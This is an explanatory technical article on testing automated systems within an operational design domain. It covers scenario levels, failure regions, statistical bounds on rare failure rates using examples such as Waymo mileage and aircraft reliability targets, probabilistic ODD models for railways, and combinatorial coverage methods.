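# Sampling an Operational Design Domain to Test AI Systems for Rare Failures

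## What an operational design domain and a test scenario are

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is intended to work. For a driving system, these are mostly road type, weather, light, speed and traffic. Engineers write ODDs for cars, trains, ships and aircraft components, and regulators ask for them because a safety claim means little without a statement of where the system will run. An evaluator then has to find out whether the AI system being evaluated, called the system under test, works throughout those conditions.

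Evaluators cannot test every situation that an ODD allows. Even on a stretch of motorway at moderate speed, the distances, speeds and manoeuvres of other drivers vary continuously, and a system close to ready for public roads will handle almost all of these situations. Evaluators therefore test a finite number of situations and use the results to infer how the system would perform in the rest. The failures that matter most are rare, so they are hard to find, and a test that finds none is hard to interpret.

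### Domains for a car and for an aircraft component

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (a person does all the driving) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). At Level 2 the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 the driver can stop supervising but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the system reaches a safe state by itself if nobody takes over. The levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work but don't specify where the system can do its part, so the standard pairs each level with an ODD, which is limited for every level except 0 and 5. The first version, from 2014, used the phrase "driving mode",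 which SAE International later rejected as imprecise and too narrow.

A system's level alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature that works in mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much more demanding.

A real ODD can be quite short. In June 2023 the California DMV (2023) gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system. The permit allowed it to operate only on highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. It excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads, and any weather found to affect the system's performance. Mercedes-Benz adds that the system is available only in dense traffic. The exclusion of weather that affects performance is a little circular, because someone must already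 know how the system copes with a drizzle to know whether that drizzle lies inside the domain.

Aviation engineers have long specified operating conditions for aircraft, and they have adapted the ODD to components that contain machine learning. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe an example component used during takeoff. Its ODD has two parameters, which are airspeed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The domain is an irregular pentagon within those limits because the aircraft should not operate at some combinations of speed and altitude. The learned model inside the component has a smaller domain, which starts at sea level because the example has too little data on takeoffs from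 below it.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

### Four ways to describe a scenario

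An ODD lists conditions, and a test needs events. Engineers call a snapshot of the road and everyone on it a scene, and a sequence of scenes over time a scenario. Take a cut-in. The system under test is driving a car along a motorway when another car moves into its lane just ahead and then brakes. Three numbers describe it:

- the gap, meaning the distance between the two cars at the moment of the cut-in;
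- the closing speed, meaning how much faster the rear car is travelling at that moment;
- the braking of the car in front, meaning how quickly it then loses speed.

People who work on safety need to discuss such events at different levels of detail. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) noted that experts discussing hazards want ordinary language, while a test rig requires exact values in a machine-readable file. Because these needs conflict, they proposed three levels (functional, logical and concrete). A fourth, the abstract scenario, was first defined in 2021 and sits between functional and logical. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still uses all four.

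| Level | Form | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | Another car cuts in ahead on a motorway and brakes |
| Abstract | Formal constraints on who is where, and in what order | The other car is first in a neighbouring lane, later in the same lane and ahead, and after that its speed falls |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Gap 5 to 50 m; closing speed 0 to 18 m/s; braking 0 to 6 m/s² |
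| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Gap 12 m; closing speed 6 m/s; braking 3 m/s² |

The ranges in the third row are illustrative, but the ODD constrains them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes the ODD as the input to the step from functional to logical scenarios. Here the upper limit on closing speed comes from DRIVE PILOT's speed cap of 40 miles per hour, or just under 18 metres per second. If the car ahead is moving forward, the gap cannot close faster than that.

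*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) describes abstract scenarios as declarative and logical scenarios as imperative. An abstract scenario states what must hold and leaves a program to find movements that satisfy it. The abstract cut-in above therefore covers cars coming from the left or the right, abruptly or in a slow drift, while the logical version covers only the variations its three parameters allow.

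Neurohr and colleagues define a logical scenario mathematically as a map from a parameter space to concrete scenarios. The logical cut-in is then a three-dimensional box, and each point in it is one test. Menzel and colleagues also allowed for relations between parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the car it overtakes. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners mostly ignored these relations, and the common file format for scenarios never standardised them. An evaluator who varies each parameter independently can therefore test combinations that never occur in real traffic.

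The original definition of a concrete scenario was also ambiguous. It could mean only the starting conditions or the whole recorded sequence of scenes. A scenario used for testing has to leave open what the system under test does. The concrete cut-in fixes where the other car enters and how hard it brakes, and the system's response is the test result.

### The domain, the traffic and what the system can handle

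An ODD defines which situations the system may meet, and the operational distribution describes how often each one occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare this distribution with the "operational profile" of software engineering, a probability distribution over the inputs that a program receives in use. They describe an ODD as such a profile without the probabilities. For example, two owners of the same car share an ODD, but if one commutes through a crowded city interchange and the other uses a quiet rural motorway, their operational distributions will be very different because the commuter will meet far more close cut-ins.

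An ODD records the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate, which may differ from the conditions it can handle. The ODD can be narrower for reasons unrelated to engineering, and SAE International mentions revenue and risk management as examples. InsideEVs reported Mercedes' claim that DRIVE PILOT could technically run faster than 40 miles per hour and that the limit was mostly due to government regulation. The permit is not evidence for or against this claim.

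A system can also encounter conditions outside its stated domain in real use. In the takeoff example of Kaakai and colleagues, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the design had not excluded these aircraft, the component would encounter speeds up to perhaps Mach 0.5 in service, outside the stated domain. Kaakai and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which a data point satisfies every stated parameter but should count as outside the ODD because the ODD omits a parameter that matters. Even extensive testing along the stated parameters may not expose the omission.

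### Failure regions and failure probability

Scenario testing is mainly meant to find a different mismatch, situations inside the ODD that the system cannot handle. The evaluator chooses what counts as a failure. For Zhao and colleagues, it can be a crash, a death, a near-miss or a human taking back control. Every number a test produces depends on this choice. For the cut-in, failure here means a collision.

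The failure region is the set of concrete scenarios in which the system fails. A made-up controller shows what one looks like. Suppose the system does nothing for half a second after the cut-in and then brakes at 8 m/s², and write g for the gap, v for the closing speed and b for the other car's braking. During the half-second the gap shrinks by 0.5v + 0.125b metres and the closing speed grows to v + 0.5b. From then on the closing speed falls by 8 − b metres per second every second. As long as the car in front is still moving, the two collide when

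g < 0.5v + 0.125b + (v + 0.5b)² / (2(8 − b)).

With a closing speed of 6 m/s, the system needs a gap of 5.25 metres if the other car doesn't brake and 9 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². The concrete scenario in the table has a 12-metre gap and ends with 3 metres to spare, but the same scenario with an 8-metre gap ends in a collision. This failure region is a single block in one corner of the box, where gaps are short and speeds differ a lot. A learned system's failure region may not have such a simple shape, and the system might also fail in an isolated pocket that no one could have predicted from a formula.

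Failure probability is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn from the operational distribution. Zhao and colleagues write it as an integral over the whole parameter space D of the ODD:

θ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx, taken over all x in D.

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) equals 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the operational distribution. The integral adds up how often the failing scenarios occur, which has little to do with how much of the box they fill. At a closing speed of 6 m/s and braking of 3 m/s², the made-up controller fails for gaps between 5 and 9 metres, about 9 percent of the range. But if only one in 10,000 such cut-ins in real traffic has a gap under 9 metres, the failure probability among them is one in 10,000.

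The cut-in has only three parameters, which is very few. Menzel and colleagues note that the word "truck" alone may call for dimensions, weight and engine power. Testing ten values of each parameter takes 1,000 tests for three parameters and 10 billion for ten. At one second per test, 10 billion tests would take more than 300 years of computing, and they would still skip the infinitely many values between those tested on each parameter. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which a regular grid like this, the obvious strategy, overlooked scenarios more critical than any it contained.

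### Three aims an evaluator may have

An evaluator might test a system across this space to find a failure, to show that none exists, or to estimate how often one occurs. People tend to call all three "testing", but a good set of tests for one aim can be nearly useless for another.

Finding a failure, or falsification, has the least demanding requirements. One collision is enough, however rarely the scenario occurs, and the evaluator can search wherever failures seem likely, usually in a simulator. Showing that no failure exists means making a claim about every point in the box, including the untested ones. A finite number of successful tests cannot support that claim without an assumption about how much the system's behaviour can change between tested points. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator must either draw tests from the operational distribution or know exactly how the tests depart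 from it.

Software engineers have long separated debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which judges whether a product is good enough to release. Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to cars. Driving many miles suits acceptance testing because it amounts to sampling at random from the operational distribution, while picking scenarios from each part of the ODD suits debug testing. They also cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer could fix many of these bugs and barely reduce the probability of failure.

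The mapping is only approximate, though. There is no formal proof that hand-picked scenarios find more faults than random ones, and Zhao and colleagues point to conditions, not especially unusual ones, in which random testing does better. Chosen scenarios can also yield an estimate of risk if the evaluator knows how likely each type of scenario is and how its parameters are distributed. Coverage, the share of defined categories that a test set has exercised, does not yield such an estimate, even at 100 percent.

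Random testing, by contrast, can miss rare failures. In the example of the made-up controller, one cut-in in 10,000 falls in the failing range, so an evaluator who draws 1,000 cut-ins at random from traffic has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no collision. Someone searching for failures would try the shortest gap first and find a collision immediately, but wouldn't learn how often such collisions happen in traffic.

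## How many representative tests bound a rare failure rate

If an evaluator tests cut-ins drawn at random from real traffic and sees no collisions, the failure rate may still be above zero. But the evaluator can rule out any rate high enough that seeing no collisions would have been surprising.

### The 3/p rule

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the evaluator chooses n so that this probability is at most 5 percent:

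(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To claim that fewer than one in 10,000 cut-ins ends in a collision, a tester needs 29,956 cut-ins without a collision. With 1,000 collision-free cut-ins, the tester can claim only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is. A system that fails with probability p or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Once a system has passed, the chance that its failure probability is below p also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

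If failures occur, the evaluator needs more tests to support the same bound. With one failure the number rises to about 4.7/p, and with three to about 7.8/p.

### From 275 million miles to the robotaxi fleets

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies this formula to self-driving cars by treating every mile as one test. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so showing that the fleet matches human drivers would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash.

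When Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that fleet, has since covered roughly the 275 million miles they calculated. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 320 million by the end of September.

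Those miles included about 180 injury crashes, based on the rate El Español gives of 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but the federal definition includes any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports a 95 percent reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. That implies human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had about 3, regardless of fault.

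Three events in 271.3 million miles put the rate of serious crashes below about 2.9 per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence. The human benchmark is about 21, so Waymo has easily enough miles to show that its rate is lower. It doesn't have enough to show the same for deaths, and Clubic notes that it has too few to report fatal crashes separately. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If all three were fatal, the bound is 2.9.

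Waymo compiled these figures itself. According to Clubic, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied about 50 million of the driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. In Austin, though, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

### Premises behind the count

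The 3/p rule assumes that the evaluator draws tests from the operational distribution, that the tests are independent, and that neither the system nor its environment changes. Road mileage does not fully satisfy any of these assumptions.

A measured crash rate depends on the operational distribution. Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways, while the national death rate covers every kind of road. Waymo advises against comparing its record with the national average because crash rates vary so much by place. Its benchmark for human drivers is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A fleet could cut its crash rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, with no change to the software. El Español reports that Waymo plans to open in Toronto in 2028, but its current cities get no significant snow, so more miles in Phoenix will provide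 very little evidence about how its cars would perform in a Canadian winter.

Tests are not independent when many of them are near-copies of each other. If 30,000 cut-ins come in batches of ten, and the ten in a batch always pass or fail together, they count as only 3,000 independent tests. The failure rate they can rule out then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Cars in a fleet also share software, so a flaw in handling unlit traffic lights could affect hundreds of them during a single power cut.

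Software updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. The 271.3 million miles go back to 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, so they combine the records of many versions. If miles from earlier versions didn't count, Waymo would have to freeze its software for more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles at the current pace. A version used for one quarter collects 50 million miles, and even with no deaths, this shows only that its death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles.

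Most updates presumably make the system safer, so discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful. To use them, engineers sometimes apply software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the decline in failures as developers fix bugs. Zhao and colleagues warn that engineers cannot trust these models in advance. The models are especially weak for software that already fails rarely, and even one that has generally worked for a system can make a seriously wrong prediction.

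The environment also changes, through new roads, roadworks and the behaviour of other drivers. The human benchmark changes as well. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, with much of the drop due to better vehicle design.

### Two testers and one system

The choice of tests can change the result even when the system and its environment stay fixed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that distinguishes photographs of dogs from those of cats. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and a customer in Germany is guaranteed 90 percent accuracy overall.

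The customer hires two experienced testers, who select 1,000 images each. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an average accuracy of 94 percent, while the second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. The first would approve the system and the second would reject it, although both counted correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and the system's true accuracy there is 90.7 percent.

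Either tester could have recovered this figure by weighting the two accuracies by the real proportions: 4/7 × 95 + 3/7 × 85 = 90.7. But the first tester tested only 100 dogs, so their weighted result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a representative sample of the same size. Weighting also can't correct for a class that is missing from the test set.

### Building the operational distribution for a railway

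A tester can look up the proportions of dogs and cats, but no table lists how often a train that has to detect obstacles will encounter a sharp curve, fog and a car on a crossing together. Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here is a structured description of everything that can occur in the ODD, with each property divided into a finite number of classes, such as short, medium and long track sections. Every combination of classes is an abstract test case, and the extension assigns it a probability.

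A standard tool for such probabilities is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the choices at earlier nodes. Someone has to enter these conditional probabilities in tables, which become too large to maintain for a whole ODD. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller for simpler information and uses an algorithm to compute the tables.

The modeller begins with marginal frequencies, meaning how often each class occurs overall. Weather records give the share of foggy days, and railway institutes can supply the share of each line type. In the example, 10 percent of lines are urban, 40 percent are freight, and left and right curves are equally likely.

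The modeller then defines dependencies between properties. Some are logical, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are functional, where one property roughly follows another according to a specified function. For example, temperature rises towards midday and then falls. Faster types of line have longer sections and gentler curves, which the modeller can express by ordering the classes and marking the relation as linear.

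The algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps every marginal frequency exactly and follows the stated dependency as closely as possible. Write i for the line type, j for the curvature class and F(i) for the curvature that the dependency predicts. The algorithm chooses the joint probabilities P(i, j) that minimise

Σ distance(j, F(i)) × P(i, j), summed over all i and j.

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of track sections belong to high-speed lines and 60 percent to urban ones, and that 70 percent of sections are gentle and 30 percent sharp. The modeller pairs high-speed with gentle and urban with sharp, but there are too few sharp sections to match all the urban ones. The best solution makes all the high-speed sections gentle and splits the urban ones evenly, so the network's table for urban lines shows 50 percent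 sharp and 50 percent gentle. If the real relationship is looser, the modeller can add noise, which spreads some probability to neighbouring classes without changing the marginal frequencies.

Once the network is complete, a program can sample from it by drawing a line type, then the number of sections (three to seven), then a length, curvature and direction for each section. Within each class, the program picks an exact value at random, so a "fast" train with a range of 50 to 150 km/h might travel at 87 km/h. It joins the sections into a track and adds signals, road crossings, a station, weather and moving cars. A simulator can then turn the result into images for the obstacle detector.

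The number of samples depends on the required failure rate, p₀. Since a real detector will sometimes fail, Wiesbrock gives a formula for a system whose true rate p is expected to be about half of p₀:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the risk of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, β is the risk of accepting one that fails at rate p₀, and each z is the matching point on the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5 percent). With both risks at 5 percent, n is about 31.5/p₀, roughly ten times the failure-free number. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system must detect 99.9999 percent of people on the track. Testing it takes about 31.5 million scenes with a person on the track, or 3 million if the system misses no one.

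A good average can also hide a bad result for one group. Wiesbrock considers a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, and the two groups are equally common, it roughly meets the requirement on average. Wiesbrock therefore applies the requirement to each group separately, so each group needs the full number of tests, drawn from its own distribution.

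The method has had only an exploratory trial, in a German research project on automated trains. In the worked example, cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing, and many of the frequencies are uniform. I think rare combinations of conditions are a more serious problem. Good records can show how often fog occurs and how often cars use a crossing, but how often the two coincide in the model depends on which dependencies the modeller included. Suppose a detector fails only in one such combination, which occurs in one real scene in 10,000 but only one modelled scene in 100,000. The detector has about a 74 percent chance of passing all 30,000 sampled tests, but would have only about a 5 percent chance if the tests matched real frequencies.

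Wiesbrock replies that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, and reports experiments in which even rough models significantly outperformed test sets chosen to cover combinations of conditions. That is a good reason to build the model, but a confidence level calculated from it holds only for the modelled railway.

### The curse of rarity

Even with a perfect operational distribution, most random tests reveal very little about rare failures. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They contrast it with the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The curse of rarity would remain even with very few parameters, because the events of interest are so rare that nearly all the data contain almost no information about them.

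Liu and Feng's main theorem is about training, in which a neural network learns by averaging a correction over many examples. Suppose that all the useful information comes from a rare fraction ρ of the examples, and that ordinary driving adds only noise. Replacing the contributions of ordinary examples with zero then leaves the average unchanged and divides its variance by at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is useful, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The result assumes that the size of the corrections is unrelated to whether an example is rare, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. Developers must also know which examples matter, including near-misses as well as crashes.

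In testing, the difficulty comes from counting. An evaluator who sees x failures in n random tests estimates the failure probability as x/n. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)), or about 1/√(np).

For a relative error of 10 percent, the evaluator needs about 100/p tests, enough to see about 100 failures. Kalra and Paddock ask for a 95 percent confidence interval that extends 20 percent either side of the estimate, which takes about 96 failures.

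| Claim | Tests needed | For p = 1 in 10,000 | For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is below p (95% confidence, no failures) | 3/p | 30,000 | 275 million miles |
| Rate is known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 96/p | 960,000 | 8.8 billion miles |
| Rate is known with a standard error of 10% | 100/p | 1 million | 9.2 billion miles |

Comparing two similar rates also takes a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 5 percent lower, the fleet would need 215 billion miles.

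Safety improvements make the remaining failures harder to measure. Liu and Feng cite suggestions that self-driving cars should be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would mean a death rate of about one in 10 billion miles. By the 3/p rule, bounding the rate at that level would take 30 billion miles without a death, or about 140 years at Waymo's reported pace of just over 4 million miles a week. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards.

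### Can testing alone ever be enough?

Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) expressed disappointment that Kalra and Paddock did not mention this earlier work.

A common target for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, evaluators would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still take more than 300 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

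A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. Suppose an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then observes t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). For s = t this is one half, so after t failure-free hours the assessor can give the system only even odds of running another t hours without failing. To be confident that the system will run for a billion hours without failing, the assessor needs a failure-free record considerably longer than a billion hours, or good reasons for confidence before testing starts.

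Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use such reasons. Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, for example from the quality of its development or the record of similar products. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires them to express this knowledge as a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. Zhao and colleagues describe the conservative version, in which assessors state only the parts of the prior they can justify. The method then uses the test results to update every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable answer.

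Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the failure probability is at most ε with confidence φ, and wants to show that it is below a larger value p. The least favourable prior puts probability φ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where the system is bad enough to break the requirement but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

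φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

If the assessor is 90 percent sure before testing that the failure probability is at most a tenth of p, reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 0.83/p failure-free tests. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock use, that is 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no tests, while one who is only 50 percent sure needs about 3.3/p, or 300 million miles, which is slightly more than the 3/p rule requires.

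This kind of reasoning might also help with software updates. If engineers have good reason to believe that a new version is no worse than the last one, some of the earlier mileage can count as evidence for it. They would have to justify that belief for every update, though, and a change that fixes one failure can introduce another.

Littlewood and Strigini's objection is weaker when testing is combined with other evidence, but I don't think conservative Bayesian inference removes it. For the aircraft target, an assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the failure rate is even lower than the target still needs about 830 million failure-free hours. The assessor must also explain where the 90 percent came from. Zhao and colleagues regard choosing suitable priors for self-driving cars as an open problem that depends on the case.

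## Coverage by categories and combinations of conditions

Random tests mostly cover ordinary situations, and drawing them requires an operational distribution that few evaluators have. Many engineers instead list the conditions in the ODD, divide each into categories, and try to test every category, or every combination of categories, at least once. They don't need to know how often each category or combination occurs, and they can turn any gap in coverage into a new test.

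### From single conditions to covering arrays

Suppose an ODD has ten conditions, such as weather, light, road type and traffic density, and an engineer divides each into four levels. Weather could be dry, light rain, heavy rain or fog. For a continuous quantity such as speed, the levels are ranges, called bins. A cell is a combination of one level from each condition, so this ODD has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells.

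The weakest measure of coverage is the share of individual condition levels that appear in at least one test. If there are ten conditions with four levels each, four tests can cover all 40 levels. The first test uses level 1 of every condition, the second uses level 2, and so on. Coverage is then 100 percent, even if no test combined fog with darkness.

Pair coverage requires every level of each condition to occur with every level of each other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of levels each, or 720 combinations. The same idea works for any number t of conditions:

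t-way coverage = (combinations of levels from t conditions that occur in some test) / (all such combinations).

A test sets all ten conditions at once, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all combinations of t conditions takes at least 4ᵗ tests, because any t conditions have 4ᵗ combinations of values and each test covers only one of them.

| t | Combinations to cover | Combinations in each test | Tests needed, at least |
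|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Engineers call a set of tests that covers every t-way combination a covering array. For pairs among the ten four-level conditions, a simple construction takes 28 tests. It starts with a known arrangement of 16 tests that covers every pair of levels among five of the conditions. The engineer copies those five columns to the other five conditions, so each condition has a twin with the same level in every test. These 16 tests cover every pair of levels except those in which twins differ. Twelve more tests cover the missing pairs, one for each ordered pair of different levels, by giving the first level to the first five conditions and the second level to their twins. The 28 tests cover all 720 pairs but fall in only 28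 of the million cells.

The reduction in tests can be much larger. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, gives an example with 17 billion full combinations, about as many as 34 on-off switches have, in which 33 tests cover all three-way combinations and 522 cover all six-way ones. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a tool called ACTS that generates covering arrays. NIST says the tool can cover all two-way to six-way combinations with test sets that are practical for most applications.

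### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Covering every pair of conditions does little to find failures that depend on five conditions at once. In 1996, NIST began studying how many input values had to combine to trigger failures in real software. In a NASA database application, a single value was enough to trigger 67 percent of failures, two or fewer triggered 93 percent, and three or fewer triggered 98 percent. In a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, triggered about 40 percent of failures, and three or fewer triggered almost 90 percent. No failure in these studies required more than six values.

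*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) concludes that if every fault in a system is triggered by a combination of n or fewer parameters, testing all combinations of n parameters is as good as testing everything. NIST calls the tendency of faults to involve only a few parameters the interaction rule. It recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, which it describes as "effectively exhaustive" (within reason).

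The evidence for testing pairs alone is much weaker. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pair testing could have identified 50 to 97 percent of faults, depending on the study. Kuhn (2012) wrote in slides that pair testing was not enough and that the rule needed more empirical work.

The data are also biased because they come mostly from failures that users or testers ran into. A fault that needs eight unusual values at once will seldom appear in a recall record. NIST responds that several studies found the same faults with four-way to six-way testing as with exhaustive testing, but researchers can only test exhaustively when a program has few possible inputs. Kuhn notes that in the one data set about aircraft collision avoidance, researchers had planted the errors.

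Even for ordinary software, the rule has limits. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, lists timing problems, the choice of categories and more complex interactions among the problems that combinatorial testing doesn't solve. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their claim to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, which excludes a lot of driving. For example, whether a car brakes for a cyclist may depend on whether it detected the cyclist before a lorry blocked the view.

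It is an open question whether the rule holds for learned systems. One reason to doubt it is that a neural network combines all its inputs in weighted sums, whereas many faults in a conventional program lie behind a branch that usually checks only a few variables. Suppose six conditions, including rain and low sun, each lower a detector's confidence slightly, and the detector misses a pedestrian only when all six coincide. A pair-covering set will include any two of the six together, but it may never include all six. A learned system may also have weaknesses that involve only two conditions, such as wet roads at night, and pair testing would expose these immediately. An evaluator can't determine from the NIST studies which kind of weakness to expect.

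Evaluators of driving systems don't usually consider combinations of four to six conditions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that most coverage arguments treat conditions one at a time, or at most in combinations of two or three.

### EASA's demand for completeness, and an aircraft example

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more than coverage of pairs of conditions. It expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and evidence that no safety gaps remain inside the domain. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small boxes, but does not specify how an applicant should show that the boxes are small enough and the testing complete.

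EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried out a version of this in 2023. They divided a domain into parts and checked that each contained enough examples. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that the trial used only two conditions, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and that the engineers judged the result by eye. Their own method, from the German Aerospace Center, has five steps:

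1. The engineers merge related parameters where they can, for example the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that merging hides no dangerous difference.
2. They work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, while others have to come from data.
3. They remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. They divide each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
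5. They check which combinations of bins contain at least one test, write new scenarios for the empty ones, and repeat until none is empty.

Stefani and colleagues apply this to VerticalCAS, an AI-based system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. With five variables, they had nothing to merge, and for the demonstration they divided each variable's range into bins of equal width.

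| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Advice given a moment earlier | nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

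The first column of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two variables to a single bin each leaves 192,000, and two rules based on the geometry of the encounter reduce the number further.

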